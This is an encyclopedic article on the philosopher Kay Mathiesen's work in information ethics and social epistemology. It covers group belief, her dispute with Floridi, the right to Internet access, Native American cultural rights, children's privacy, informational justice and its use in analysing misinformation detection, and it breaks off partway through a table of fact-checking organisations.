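# Kay Mathiesen: Philosopher of Information Ethics

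## From philosophy to information ethics

Kay Mathiesen is a philosopher who works on information ethics, the study of moral questions about creating, storing, organising, sharing and controlling information. She also writes on social epistemology, which studies how people gain or lose knowledge through other people, groups and institutions. She is an associate professor at Northeastern University in Boston and holds a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Irvine, according to her staff profile, *Kay Mathiesen*. Before Northeastern she worked at the School of Information Resources and Library Science at the University of Arizona in Tucson, her address on *The Human Right to Internet Access* (2012).

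A library school is a reasonable place for a moral philosopher to work, because librarians have to decide whether to stock a book that many readers find racist, whether to charge fees, and what to do when the police ask who borrowed what. The overview *Information Ethics* traces the term to library and information science, and to computer science, in the early 1980s. The *Journal of Information Ethics* began in 1992, and the *International Review of Information Ethics*, which later published Mathiesen's article on internet access, followed in 2004. Moral theory was less common. In *Toward a Political Philosophy of Information*, Mathiesen (2015) described library and information science as a discipline that mostly tests theories, discovers facts and develops systems, and said that work on questions of value might therefore need some introduction there. She added that few people in information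 ethics drew explicitly on contemporary political philosophy.

Her early work had little to do with libraries. *Game theory in business ethics* (Mathiesen, 1999) addressed a dispute over game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The philosopher Robert Solomon objected to the picture of human nature he found in the theory, and the economist Ken Binmore answered that Solomon had misunderstood it. Mathiesen argued that critics kept misunderstanding game theory partly because of how it is taught. Students usually meet it first through the prisoner's dilemma, a story about two criminals deciding whether to betray each other. Neither the theory nor its applications commit anyone to a view of what motivates people. Game theory therefore cannot be a complete ethics, if a complete ethics has to include an account of motivation, but nothing in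 it is contrary to ethics.

### What a group believes and what it answers for

People say that a jury believes the defendant guilty, or that a company knew its product was dangerous. The simplest reading of such sentences, that most of the members believe the claim, does not fit every case. A committee can settle on one candidate as the best for a job even though every member privately prefers somebody else. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose work shaped much of this debate, proposed that a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to upholding it as a body. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* describes a closely related idea, joint acceptance, as the most widely held account of how groups come to have justified views. Members who jointly accept a claim commit themselves to acting as if it were true, but they need not believe it.

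The difficulty is that people can decide to accept something for reasons that have no bearing on its truth. For example, the directors of a tobacco firm might adopt the position that smoking is harmless because their lawyers advised it. They would have jointly accepted the position and would act on it, but evidence would have played no part in their decision. In "The Epistemic Features of Group Belief", published in *Episteme*, Mathiesen moved the debate from whether groups literally have beliefs to whether their views can have the features that make a belief a candidate for knowledge, which she argued matters more for a theory of knowledge. Such a belief aims at truth and is rational in the light of the evidence. She thought that group views can have these features, but that on Gilbert's account they probably would not.

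A defender of joint acceptance can reply that once we know the group's reasons, we can ask whether they rest on adequate evidence or came from a reliable process, and that the tobacco firm fails this test. This seems right as far as it goes. It lets an outsider evaluate the firm's view, but it does not explain why a position the directors chose for convenience resembles a belief rather than a policy. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because philosophers commonly group Mathiesen with Gilbert, among those who base a group's knowledge on its members' commitments. A rival model bases that knowledge on a division of labour, in which each person may hold only a piece.

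Much of the later work that uses her article is in the philosophy of science, where a large research team may publish a result that no single member could vouch for. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists citing works by K. Brad Wray on collective knowledge in science, Kristina Rolin on group justification and Susann Wagenknecht on research groups. Mathiesen edited a 2007 issue of the journal *Social Epistemology* on collective knowledge. In it, Raul Hakli asked whether a group could have knowledge without belief, which would avoid the dispute about group minds. Don Fallis, a philosopher who became a regular co-author of hers, also contributed. In 2013 he and Mathiesen published a reply to a critic, Vähämaa, about what groups aim for when they seek knowledge.

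If a group can hold a view and act on it, it may also be to blame for what it does. Mathiesen took up the responsibility of groups and their members in "We're All in This Together", published in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Responsibility* describes two objections to blaming groups. Some critics doubt that a group, as distinct from its members, can be a moral agent. Others grant that it can for the sake of argument, but object that blaming groups is unfair to individuals. If a company dumps waste in a river and the blame spreads evenly over its employees, an employee who opposed the dumping has a fair complaint. Yet if the company alone carries the blame, the managers who gave the order may escape it. Any account of collective responsibility has to explain how the group's share of the blame relates to the members' shares.

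Mathiesen remained interested in groups. Her profile describes her subject as the ethics of "persons and communities" in their dealings with information. In 2012 she published a defence of Native Americans' rights over their traditional cultural expressions, an issue in which a people as a whole has a stake, as well as its individual members.

### A map of information ethics

Mathiesen gives her fullest guide to the field in her 2015 paper. She treats information ethics as a branch of practical ethics, alongside medical and business ethics. The three fields overlap. For example, a phone app that records its user's pulse and meals raises a privacy question that belongs to all of them.

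Mathiesen sorts questions in information ethics by scale. The smallest-scale questions are about what an individual ought to do, such as whether it is wrong to download pirated music or secretly monitor a child's Facebook account. Professional ethics concerns the obligations and powers that come with a role, such as those of a librarian deciding whether to withhold a book or an engineer whose government wants data about users. The largest-scale questions are about how a society should organize its common life, such as whether a state may restrict speech to preserve social harmony and when a citizen may leak classified documents.

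The case of the police officer at the library desk shows why the scales need separating. A professional code may require the librarian to protect readers' confidentiality, but it cannot settle whether the law should let the police demand the records, because the law binds people who never joined the profession. Mathiesen holds that many of the most pressing issues in the field, including surveillance and intellectual property, are political in this sense. Many are also international. Political philosophers long treated equality and rights as matters between a state and its own citizens, but the United States can collect data on people in other countries, and agreements on patents and copyright bind poor countries as well as rich ones. She therefore asks what a government owes to the informational privacy of foreigners, and whether the present rules on intellectual property are fair to developing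 nations.

Some moral theories judge an act by its consequences alone, while others give weight to duties, virtues or relationships. Mathiesen adopts principlism to answer questions in information ethics, rather than choosing one theory for all purposes. This approach, familiar from medical ethics, uses "mid-level principles" such as respect for autonomy. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both accept that principle for their own reasons, so a public body can use it without first settling which of them is right. She also prefers principlism to deciding every case afresh, because a government needs general guidance to make policy.

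Principlism also has a familiar weakness, which is that principles conflict and a list of them does not rank them. For example, there may be reason to seal a court record to protect privacy and reason to open it to provide access to information. Mathiesen comes closest to an answer when she draws on the theory of rights, which she thinks resembles principlism because there are several rights and people must exercise each in light of the others. This describes the task of weighing principles but does not carry it out. She also requires that political principles be justifiable to everyone they govern. This requirement is meant to constrain the weighing, and it shapes her arguments about particular rights.

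### The disagreement with Floridi

The map leaves open whose interests count. Mathiesen's usual contrast is with Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher whose much broader theory is also called information ethics. The dispute goes back to her article "What is Information Ethics?" (2004), which challenged Floridi and the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. Karen Mather answered in *Object oriented goodness* (2004), arguing that the disputed concepts look different when approached through object-oriented modelling, a way of describing systems that comes from software design. Two years later, Floridi replied in an endnote to *Information Ethics, Its Nature and Scope*, endorsing Mather's criticism.

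Floridi based his reply on a simple model in which a person uses information as a resource, produces information, and affects an environment made of information. He read Mathiesen as confining the field to the informational needs and states of the moral agent, and presenting this as the only correct interpretation. He argued that any such restriction fails in ordinary cases. Censorship harms people both as readers and as writers, misinformation involves all three parts of the model, and mass surveillance does not fit neatly under any of them. He concluded that an adequate theory must cover information from creation to destruction.

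Mathiesen's later work is compatible with almost all of Floridi's argument so far, and he allowed that other approaches might share this part of his programme. Her 2015 definition ranges from the creation of information to its control. Her later framework of informational justice covers people as seekers, sources and subjects of information, so it includes the writer and the person written about as well as the reader. Floridi's point is a good objection to a theory concerned only with access, but it has little force against her later position.

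They disagree about Floridi's next step. He proposes to describe everything that exists as an informational object, much as a chemist might describe everything by its chemical composition. He holds that each such object has some intrinsic worth simply because it exists, though that worth may be tiny and other considerations may override it. He calls evil "entropy", by which he means the destruction, corruption or depletion of these objects, not entropy in the physicist's sense. In his view, agents ought not to cause entropy, ought to prevent and remove it, and ought to help informational objects flourish.

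Floridi claims that people, animals, books and stones share a minimal moral standing, and that some of them may have much more. He expressly rejects the caricature of this view as an ethics for computer files, and the suggestion that he ranks people with stones. Mathiesen explains the dispute using the term "moral patient", which means anything that deserves moral concern, and Floridi counts everything as a moral patient.

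In her answer, Mathiesen leaves open whether non-human beings are moral patients and denies that human interests automatically take priority over theirs. She holds that human beings are a distinctive kind of moral patient, that most questions in information ethics concern how people treat one another, and that one can usefully study what people owe each other while setting questions about other beings aside for now. This position is more modest than the one Floridi attributed to her in 2006.

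For Mathiesen, burning a library is wrong because of what it does to people. Readers lose access, authors lose their audience, and a community may lose the record of its past. Floridi can agree and add that destroying the books is itself an evil, even if nobody would ever have opened them. His main argument for this addition is that moral concern has already spread from citizens to all human beings, and for many people to animals and ecosystems, so anyone who would limit it to living things needs to explain why.

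The challenge has some force against someone who says, without giving a reason, that only living things matter, but it does not establish that everything matters. Brey (2008) found no convincing argument in Floridi's work for the claim that everything has intrinsic value, and suggested a repair under which many inanimate things deserve respect because of their actual or potential value for persons. Under that repair, the burnt library would matter because of its value for persons, which is roughly where Mathiesen starts. Floridi also concedes that his theory is not immediately useful for solving specific problems, though he thinks it supplies the concepts that guide their solution and points to applications in privacy and the digital divide. Mathiesen's starting point therefore seems better for deciding questions such as whether a library should charge fees. It leaves open what else has moral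 standing, as she says it should.

### The Information Ethics Roundtable

In 2002, before this exchange began, Mathiesen and Fallis founded the Information Ethics Roundtable, a yearly academic meeting. It has drawn people from library and information science, computer science, communications, law, politics, psychology and philosophy, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern to host 17th Annual Information Ethics Roundtable to discuss human bias*. This mix suits the subject, because neither a lawyer's knowledge of what a privacy statute permits nor a computer scientist's knowledge of what a database can reveal settles what the people in the database are owed. Mathiesen helped to organise the first seventeen meetings. The seventeenth, in 2019, gave as much time to discussion as to formal papers so that participants could work through ideas together. Mathiesen and Fallis also wrote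 a chapter on information ethics and the library profession for a handbook edited by Kenneth Himma and Herman Tavani.

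## Rights to information and to the Internet

In May 2011 Frank La Rue, the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote in a report that every state should make universal access to the Internet a priority. Many commentators took him to mean that access is a human right, though he did not quite say so. Vinton Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the Internet, objected in the *New York Times* in January 2012. He argued that technology enables people to exercise their rights but is not itself a right.

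Mathiesen answered Cerf later that year. She assumes that human rights exist and that the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights lists most of them correctly, instead of beginning with a theory of what grounds them. She takes them to be minimum standards that protect people's basic interests against common threats from states and other powerful bodies. She aims to show that anyone who accepts the rights in the Declaration should also accept a right to Internet access.

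### From the printing press to the Internet

Mathiesen agrees with Cerf that Internet access is not a primary right, but she thinks it is a derived right, one that follows from a more basic right under particular circumstances. She compares it to freedom of the press, a phrase that people now use for the freedom of journalists but that originally meant the freedom to use a printing press. Societies without presses, or with few readers, had no need of this freedom. But Mathiesen calls it absurd for a government that controls every newspaper and publisher to defend itself by saying that it respects free speech and that print is only one technical means of exercising it. Such a government would be allowing people a right while forbidding the activities in which they would exercise it.

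She compares the Internet of 2012 to the press at the time people began to claim a right to publish. Newspapers were closing, governments were moving services online, and each new user made the network more useful to the others. She concludes that if freedom of the press is a human right, so is the freedom to publish and read online without state interference.

This is a good answer to Cerf's general claim about technology, but it shows only that the state must not interfere with Internet users. Freedom of the press has never required governments to give people printing presses, so Mathiesen needs a further argument to show that states must help people get online.

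### Communication as a linchpin right

Mathiesen's argument starts from the right to communicate, by which she means the rights to express oneself and to obtain information. She applies to communication each of the four ways that, on the philosopher James Nickel's account, one right can support another.

| How one right supports another | General example | Support from communication |
|---|---|---|
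| Protect: it guards the other right against a common threat | Private property protects privacy against arbitrary searches | Free religious speech protects worship against state suppression |
| Remedy: it gives people a way to respond to violations | Voters can act against a government that violates their other rights | People can report a violation and find out how to seek redress |
| Preserve: it keeps the institutions behind the other right from decaying | Public trials make courts harder to corrupt | News of what the state is doing makes secret violations harder |
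| Empower: it helps people use and benefit from the other right | Education helps people benefit from the right to work | Information about jobs and training gives jobseekers a real choice |

Mathiesen calls communication a linchpin right because other human rights cannot properly function without it. For example, someone who knows nothing about the candidates can still cast a ballot, but the vote does not express a preference. Citizens also need information to meet their obligations to other people. Americans had to learn of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison before they could press their government to stop them.

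She also suggests that people who cannot communicate may have no rights, because having a right involves the authority to complain when somebody violates it. This seems too strong, since a prisoner held without any outside contact still has a right not to be tortured. Mathiesen herself grants that small children and animals may have rights they cannot claim. Her argument requires only the weaker claim that rights protect people poorly when they cannot find out about those rights or speak up for them.

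Once a technology becomes an accepted means of communication, people without it are at a serious disadvantage in using their rights. States must therefore ensure that people have meaningful access, including the basic skills to use the technology. Cerf supposed that a right to Internet access would oblige governments to supply every household with a computer and a connection. Mathiesen replies that a state must ensure that suitable arrangements exist but can leave much of the work to others. Broadband cost 17% of average income in developing countries, compared with 1.5% in industrialised ones, but its price in developing countries halved between 2006 and 2011. Where the market leaves people out, the state can subsidise poor users or support public libraries with computers open to everyone. A poor state may also move towards the goal gradually and put basic medical care first.

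Mathiesen published the article "The Human Right to a Public Library" in 2013. Her later work cites it in support of a human right of access to information.

### Ethiopia and the watching state

Mathiesen argues that the right to communicate can depend on the Internet even where hardly anyone uses it, as in Ethiopia, where only 1.7% of people were online by the estimate she used. She says that people take up the Internet quickly wherever it becomes available, and that the Ethiopian government's efforts to control it showed that officials already saw it as a threat. She adds that countries without access will fall behind in education and trade. Finally, she warns that if we assume people who lack the Internet do not need it, we help to keep them offline, when their own government's neglect may be the reason they lack it.

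The last reply is the best one, because widespread illiteracy is not evidence that people have no need to read. The point about official fears is weaker, because a government may fear a network that only a small minority uses. Such fear supports a right against censorship, but a farmer whose neighbours, customers and local officials are all offline does not yet suffer the disadvantage that Mathiesen describes. Mobile phones, which 29% of Ethiopians had, might have helped such a farmer more than Internet access at the time. Her argument therefore supports a full right against interference in Ethiopia and a duty to work towards access over time.

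The other hard case is a government that welcomes the Internet because it makes people easier to control. Such governments filter websites, watch users, ban anonymous posts and pay people to praise them. Mathiesen answers that most of these practices violate the right to the Internet itself. Filtering is censorship, while surveillance frightens people out of speaking and violates their right to privacy. Propaganda does not strictly violate the right to the Internet, but false information about policy undermines people's right to a say in their government. Her general answer is that human rights work only as a system. She gives the same answer to the fear that the Internet will spread Western culture at the expense of others, and would respond by upholding the right to culture and encouraging local content in local languages.

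So abuse of the Internet is no argument against a right to access it, though it may be an argument against connecting people to a network that their government controls, because they could end up less free than before. Mathiesen says that the Internet can support human rights when those who regulate, design and provide it are committed to them, but in many countries they are not. Merten Reglitz (2020), in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access*, addresses this problem by including in the right a requirement that access be unmonitored, uncensored, and free of charge for people who cannot afford it, so a connection that the state monitors does not fulfil the right.

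### Why this technology?

In *Is There A Human Right To Internet Access?* (2017), the philosopher Jesse Tomalty observes that useful things are not always human rights. Shoes help people to move about freely, but it would be strange to declare a human right to them. Tomalty distinguishes natural rights, which all people have because they are human, from the legal human rights in international treaties. She denies that Internet access can be a natural right, since the ancient Greeks had no interest in it. This objection does not apply to legal human rights, because treaties already protect things that belong to particular periods, such as nationality and trade unions.

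Tomalty agrees with much of Mathiesen's argument. She holds that freedom of expression requires adequate opportunities to speak, which a person who may publish only in one little-read newspaper does not have. She thinks one could derive a legal right to Internet access from this requirement, but doubts that one should, because treaties are hard to update and the Internet may soon be obsolete.

Mathiesen holds that human rights depend on the threats people face now, so the ancient Greeks' lack of the Internet does not count against her view. Obsolescence is not much of a problem either. She concludes that states must secure access to "currently essential information technologies", which include the Internet, and this duty would continue if the Internet were replaced. But the same wording shows the limit of her argument. The need to communicate establishes a right to adequate means of communication,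 and therefore a right to the Internet only where no other means would be adequate.

Mathiesen does not say exactly how much a technology must contribute before people have a right to it. Shoes would satisfy Nickel's fourth relation, since they help people use their freedom of movement. Reglitz (2023), also drawing on Nickel, proposes a stricter test in *The socio-economic argument for the human right to internet access*. A supporting right must be practically indispensable to some other right, as basic healthcare is, or highly effective in supporting a range of them. A free press meets the second condition because journalism informs citizens far more effectively than they could inform themselves by attending trials and following politics in person. Money for private tutors fails the test because, although it is useful for education, nobody has a duty to provide it. Since few things pass,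 the test also answers the worry that new human rights will weaken the old ones.

Reglitz counts Mathiesen among those who defend Internet access by appeal to political and civil rights, and adds an argument from social and economic rights, such as those to education, healthcare, work and social security. Reglitz argues that Internet access has become practically necessary for an adequate opportunity to enjoy many of these rights, even at a minimum or medium level. Anyone who endorses an end has strong reason to endorse the means necessary to it, so those who endorse these rights have strong reason to accept a right to Internet access.

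Mathiesen had mentioned both work and health, but she argued from people's need for information. Reglitz links them to the Internet more directly. For example, if people can claim a benefit only through a website, those who are offline lose the money, however well informed they are. This argument makes the case for a right to the Internet in particular much stronger wherever schools, employers and public offices have moved online.

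Reglitz also argues in the earlier article that people need the Internet to influence global companies and institutions, over which they have no vote. In 2002 Nestlé demanded $6 million from Ethiopia over a company that a former government had nationalised. It settled for $1.5 million after thousands of people emailed in protest. Very few Ethiopians were online, so the case mostly shows what Internet users elsewhere could do on their behalf, and gives less support to the claim that each person needs access.

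The two philosophers also differ over who must pay. Mathiesen notes that richer states may have to help poorer ones, but sets the matter aside. Reglitz (2024), in *Human Rights as Protections of a Minimally Decent Human Life*, makes the international community a secondary guarantor of every human right, with duties to act when a state cannot or will not. This matters in practice because 96% of the 2.9 billion people offline in 2021 lived in developing countries.

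### Justifying rights to people who disagree

Mathiesen's defence of Internet access takes the Universal Declaration for granted. In her 2015 paper, she asks how one could justify such principles to people with very different religions and moralities. She begins with the American philosopher John Rawls, who called a person's general view of human nature and the good life a "comprehensive conception" and thought that free people will always disagree about such views. Mathiesen compares arguing for a law from one's own conception to insisting on speaking English to people who know only Spanish.

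Rawls proposed that people can still reach an overlapping consensus, in which they accept the same principle for different reasons. A believer may support the separation of church and state because they think faith should be a personal commitment, while an atheist may support it to be left alone. Both hold their reasons sincerely, so neither is merely compromising. Public reason, the requirement that political principles be justifiable to everyone they govern, draws on principles with this kind of support.

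Mathiesen objects that Rawls tells us to appeal to shared reasons without explaining how we come to share them. She turns to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who would let people bring their whole outlook into public debate. By listening to one another, they may find common ground that none would have found alone, and they can check whether others really agree or have just given in. She keeps Rawls's restriction for the final result, so people may argue from their religion, but the public justification of a principle should not depend on it. Such a debate also needs access to information, because people must know their options and whether the principles they adopt are working.

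Mathiesen suggests that human rights can provide shared principles for such debates between countries. The UN consulted thinkers from many traditions when it drafted the Declaration, and governments accused of abuses now seldom reject the idea of human rights outright. They may instead deny that a particular right is a genuine human right, argue that it must be balanced against goods such as security, or point to violations elsewhere. China, for instance, answered American criticism in 2013 with a report on surveillance and gun violence in the United States. This is evidence that human rights have become a common language, but it is weaker evidence of a moral consensus, because a government can use that language for its own advantage.

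### Intellectual property

Mathiesen tests her method on Article 27 of the Declaration, which protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their work. Authors have a material interest in earning an adequate living from their work and a moral interest in receiving credit for it and preventing damaging distortions. She traces the usual justification of the material interest to John Locke, who held that we own our bodies and therefore what we make with them. The justification of the moral interest resembles Hegel's idea that a work expresses its maker's personality. Many cultures regard stories and songs as belonging to the whole community, so neither idea gives them a reason to accept the right. Mathiesen concludes that the right fails the test of public reason as the UN currently justifies it, and that it should weigh less than the right of access to information.

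Mathiesen's conclusion is provisional, since she allows that someone might find a better justification. One candidate is that paying authors encourages them to produce work that benefits everyone. This argument does not depend on Locke or Hegel, but it seems to support a useful legal arrangement more than a human right. In 2012 she had described authors' earnings as roughly that kind of arrangement.

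A more serious difficulty is that Article 27 came out of the same drafting process that Mathiesen praises as a model of overlapping consensus. If that process shows that the other rights have broad support, it should show the same for this one. She can reply that agreement on a text is only a starting point and that we must examine the reasons behind each right. But then she must also examine the reasons behind the rights she relies on, including the right to information. Her argument that public debate cannot work without information is a good start.

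### Native American traditions

Mathiesen's doubts about intellectual property may seem to conflict with her defence of Native Americans' control over their traditional stories, songs, ceremonies and knowledge. In 2006 a group of archivists, librarians, curators and representatives of fifteen indigenous communities drew up protocols for handling such material in American archives. They recommended that archives restrict access to some items, return others and, in some cases, not preserve sensitive records. By 2012 the main American associations of archivists and librarians had declined to endorse the protocols, partly out of concern for open access.

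Much of the recorded material on Native American cultural traditions came from people who had little choice about sharing it. The missionary H. R. Voth lived among the Hopi from 1893 to 1903 and, by one Hopi's account, forced his way into ceremonies and wrote down everything he saw. Libraries still hold his descriptions. In *A Defense of Native Americans’ Rights over Their Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2012), Mathiesen argued that tribes have a moral right to control access to such records, and she looked for grounds for this right that archivists could accept.

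Mathiesen rejects intellectual property as the basis for Native Americans' control over their traditional material. Incentives for new work cannot justify permanent control over old work, and many Native Americans regard their traditions as gifts from the Creator, which does not fit Locke's theory of ownership through labour. An argument from secrecy would cover only some of the material. She also cannot appeal to the Navajo belief that telling winter stories in summer causes crops to fail, since outsiders do not share it. Everyone can recognise the deep offence that misuse causes, but she doubts that there is a right not to be offended.

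Mathiesen settles on a right to privacy, which she extends from individuals to groups. A tribe's control over its culture protects it from exploitation and may make its members more willing to share. It also lets the tribe govern how others portray it. Finally, it preserves relationships within the tribe, where members may earn their place by gradually learning sacred knowledge. These three reasons correspond to three schools of moral theory, so people who disagree about theory can agree on the right. The group must hold the right jointly, because otherwise a single member could waive it for everyone.

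Critics feared that the Church of Scientology or any other group could then demand the removal of books about it. Mathiesen replies that such groups can usually guard their secrets by ordinary means, whereas colonisation exposed Native American cultures by force. That history also creates a duty of repair, which non-native Americans do not owe to the Scientologists.

Her two positions are consistent because she rejects Lockean ownership for both novelists and tribes, and bases the tribes' claim on privacy and past injustice. Her argument is weakest where the information is less clearly private. A photograph of a sacred ceremony is information about the people in it, but the protocols also cover knowledge of plants, and the medical use of a root is not obviously private. Restricting access also harms public reason, which Mathiesen herself says requires people to encounter other traditions.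 She leaves such conflicts to negotiation between tribes and archives, which must also consider tribe members who disagree with their tribe's decision.

### Children's privacy

Mathiesen also defends privacy within the family. Guides for parents, including one from the FBI, advised them to check what their children did online. In *The Internet, children, and privacy* (2013), Mathiesen argues against this advice on the grounds that children have a right to privacy from their parents. In Mathiesen's view, privacy respects the capacities children already have and helps them develop the capacity for independence and relationships.

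More serious obligations can outweigh the right, and she takes into account dangers such as websites that promote anorexia. She thinks teachers and counsellors must also respect it, but she does not want a law against parental monitoring, since such a law would probably do more harm than good.

In *Leave them kids alone?*, Alexander Bagattini (2025) classes Mathiesen's view as "anti-protectionist" and doubts that such views take enough account of children's immaturity. Social media companies design their products to exploit impulsive users, so leaving a child alone with them is not neutral. This warning is fair, though a parent who reads a child's messages does not change the product. Bagattini would allow monitoring if it is open, has a clear and proportionate purpose, and lets the child challenge it. Both philosophers oppose routine secret surveillance, and both could let a parent look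 when there is serious danger. They are more likely to disagree about a parent who openly checks a teenager's messages and listens to complaints about it. Bagattini might accept this, but for Mathiesen the teenager has still lost the privacy that friendships and growing independence require.

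## Informational justice and its use in studies of algorithms

Mathiesen argues for rights that protect people who want to look something up, people who want to publish, and tribes that outsiders have written about. In *Informational justice*, Mathiesen (2015) set out a framework for all of them. She defines informational justice as the just treatment of people as seekers, sources and subjects of information, meaning those who look for information, those who provide it and those it is about.

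Each role has its own kind of justice, which Mathiesen marks with an "i" for information. iDistributive justice is the fair distribution of access to information among those who seek it. iParticipatory justice is a fair opportunity for sources to contribute information, be heard and share in decisions about information resources. iRecognitional justice is the fair and accurate representation of people in the information that circulates.

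Suppose a local newspaper runs a story on a series of burglaries, with advice on locks and a hint that the residents of one housing estate are to blame. If the story is behind a paywall, people who cannot afford a subscription miss the advice, which is a question of iDistributive justice. If the reporter spoke to the police and several shopkeepers but to nobody on the estate, the residents have a complaint about iParticipatory justice. If the hint is false, they also have a complaint about iRecognitional justice. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Dropping the paywall would help poorer readers, but it would also spread the false hint further.

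### How much access is enough

Mathiesen develops iDistributive justice furthest. A system is just in this sense if it ensures that everyone has sufficient access to information. She describes access as a "capability sensitive resource", meaning that a society can distribute it, but how much access a person gets from the same provision depends on their abilities. A printed guide to tenants' rights gives a great deal of access to a fluent reader with good eyesight and none to a blind tenant.

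The idea of capabilities comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who uses the word to mean people's real freedom to do and be what they have reason to value. Sen's followers use the term "conversion factors" for the circumstances that let a person turn a resource into such a freedom. These may be personal (such as eyesight), social or environmental.

In *Facets of Access*, Mathiesen (2014) had already treated access as a relation and divided it into five facets: availability, reachability, findability, comprehensibility and useability. Access to the guide roughly means that somebody has written it and that the tenant can get to it, pick it out from everything else on the shelf, understand it and act on it. A library that counts only the books it owns measures availability and may miss the other four facets. Mathiesen identified the facets using a method from the philosopher Henry Shue, which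 looks for the standard threats to whatever a right protects.

Sufficiency is a more sensible standard here than equal access, because a nurse needs more medical information than an accountant does, and a town could make access equal by closing its library to everyone. But a standard of sufficiency must specify what the information should be enough for. One answer comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to function as equals in a democratic society. This would fit Mathiesen's argument that people need information to vote and to claim their other rights. It works less well for information whose value depends on who else has it. Someone who hears about a job a week after the other applicants may have enough information to apply but still lose the job because of the delay.

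Mudd and Bobadilla, in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, place Mathiesen's article among theories that follow John Rawls in distributing resources. They object that such theories neglect conversion factors. Schools, Internet connections and public libraries are of little value to people whose society is too poor or unequal for them to benefit. This objection is only partly fair to Mathiesen, since she builds conversion factors into her account of access.

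But Mudd and Bobadilla also think that measuring capabilities directly is more promising than adding them to a theory of resources. Sometimes people already have access but need stronger rules against hate speech or a better way to take part in decisions. Mathiesen can reply that iDistributive justice is only one of the three parts of her framework and that these remedies belong to the other two. This seems a good reply, although it means that a just distribution of access may leave people badly off as knowers, even if it takes capabilities into account.

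### Injustice between the well informed and the badly informed

Bagwala (2024), in *On Informational Injustice and Epistemic Exclusions*, published in *Synthese*, starts from a different problem, in which one party knows more than another and takes advantage of it. Two agents are in an informational asymmetry when one holds more informative propositions than the other on at least one topic, according to the definition reproduced in Concept Cartography's *informational asymmetry*. Informational injustice occurs if and only if someone is wronged because of their lower position in such an asymmetry.

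The victim may lack the information, like a voter whom an algorithm nudges towards a candidate without the voter's knowledge, or may be unable to use it. For example, a dishonest lawyer can dupe a client who could in principle read the same statutes but lacks the time and training. Bagwala also distinguishes injustices in dealings between agents from injustices in the social structures that arise from those dealings.

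The case of the lawyer's client shows how the two theories differ. Even if a court published every statute in plain language and the client had sufficient access by any reasonable standard, the lawyer could still cheat the client. Mathiesen's iDistributive justice does not cover this wrong. But a remote village without a library may lack sufficient access even though nobody is exploiting its ignorance. Bagwala's theory is therefore better suited to manipulation, and Mathiesen's to neglect. Bagwala's definition relies heavily on the word "wronged". A dealer who recognises a valuable vase at a flea market and buys it cheaply profits from knowing more than the seller, and people disagree about whether this wrongs the seller. Settling the case requires a theory of fair dealing, which the definition does not provide.

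Research on algorithms also uses the phrase "informational justice", but in a much narrower sense than Mathiesen's. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how people judge automated decisions, the term concerns whether the explanations people receive are candid, thorough and suited to the individual. A bank that refuses a loan without giving a reason fails by this standard.

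### Automated misinformation detection

Researchers who study social justice in library and information science propose ideas more often than they test them. *More than Lip Service* (Winberry, 2021) reviewed 247 works and classed 108 as concepts, frameworks, models or viewpoints, compared with 41 that collected and analysed data. Mathiesen's framework is also conceptual, and one of its most detailed applications comes from outside library science. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) used it to analyse the software that helps social media companies and fact-checkers look for false claims.

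They chose it because the usual approach to algorithmic fairness does not fit the problem. When an employer uses software to sort job applications, each record describes one applicant, who has one interest in the outcome. A social media post involves an author, an audience and often a person or group it describes. A mistake about the post may harm any of them, in different ways.

Neumann and colleagues also added a fourth role, sources of evidence, which is not in Mathiesen's framework. These are people who help show whether a claim is true, such as a user who reports a post, a professional fact-checker, a crowd worker paid to rate the claim, or the writer of an article that takes a position on it. They may suffer epistemic injustice, which *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an "Injustice"?* (Byskov 2020) describes as unfair discrimination against people in their capacity as knowers, based on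 prejudice about, for example, their gender, race or accent. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who developed the concept, distinguishes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads hearers to give someone's word too little credit, from hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. Neumann and colleagues are mainly concerned with testimonial injustice. A platform that gives little weight to a community's reports of abuse, for example, treats that community's members as poor witnesses.

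The extra role is useful because a platform may let people post freely and ignore everything they report, although one could object that a user who reports a post is already a source of information and that participatory justice already includes having one's view taken into account. It is harder to say whether software can commit epistemic injustice at all if the wrong requires prejudice. A program that checks only the most frequently reported posts will neglect a small community even if no one has a low opinion of its members. In later work, Fricker describes both kinds of epistemic injustice as wrongful obstacles to contributing to shared knowledge, and a program can be an obstacle without prejudice.

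#### Choosing claims to check

Detection begins with selecting claims worth checking, since human fact-checkers can examine only a few. The fact-checking website Snopes said it wrote about whatever the most readers were asking about. One research team paid people to sort sentences from political speeches into opinions, unimportant facts and facts that matter to the public, and trained a program on the results.

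A false rumour that circulates only among recent immigrants, perhaps about how to renew a visa, will do badly on either test. The immigrants lose as seekers of information because the rumour goes unchecked. If they reported it, they also lose as sources of evidence. If a false claim is about them, they may lose as subjects too, because it can damage their reputation while fact-checkers work on something more popular.

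Relaxing the rules for one group can also hurt that group. After American conservatives complained that Facebook's warning labels were biased, the company reportedly changed its standards and stopped labelling some posts that it would previously have labelled. The complaint was in effect a claim of participatory injustice against conservatives as sources of information. But conservatives were also the people most likely to read the unlabelled posts, so as seekers of information they were now less protected from false information.

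#### Retrieving evidence

The system next looks for evidence about the selected claims. It may use a commercial search engine or compare each claim with a collection of claims that people have already checked. Search engines can rank a small community's website low because it gets few visitors, even when it has the best information on the subject. Restricting the search to trusted sources does not solve this if those sources have never covered the community. Some systems also weight evidence by credibility ratings from the public, so a reliable outlet may count for little if most raters have never heard of it.

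Professional fact-checkers are unevenly spread around the world. Neumann and colleagues counted the fact-checking organisations on each continent, using a list from the Duke Reporters' Lab that they date to 2016.

| Continent | Fact-checking organisations | Organisations per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 81 | 136 |
| Europe | 99 | 133 |
| Australia | 5 | 119 |
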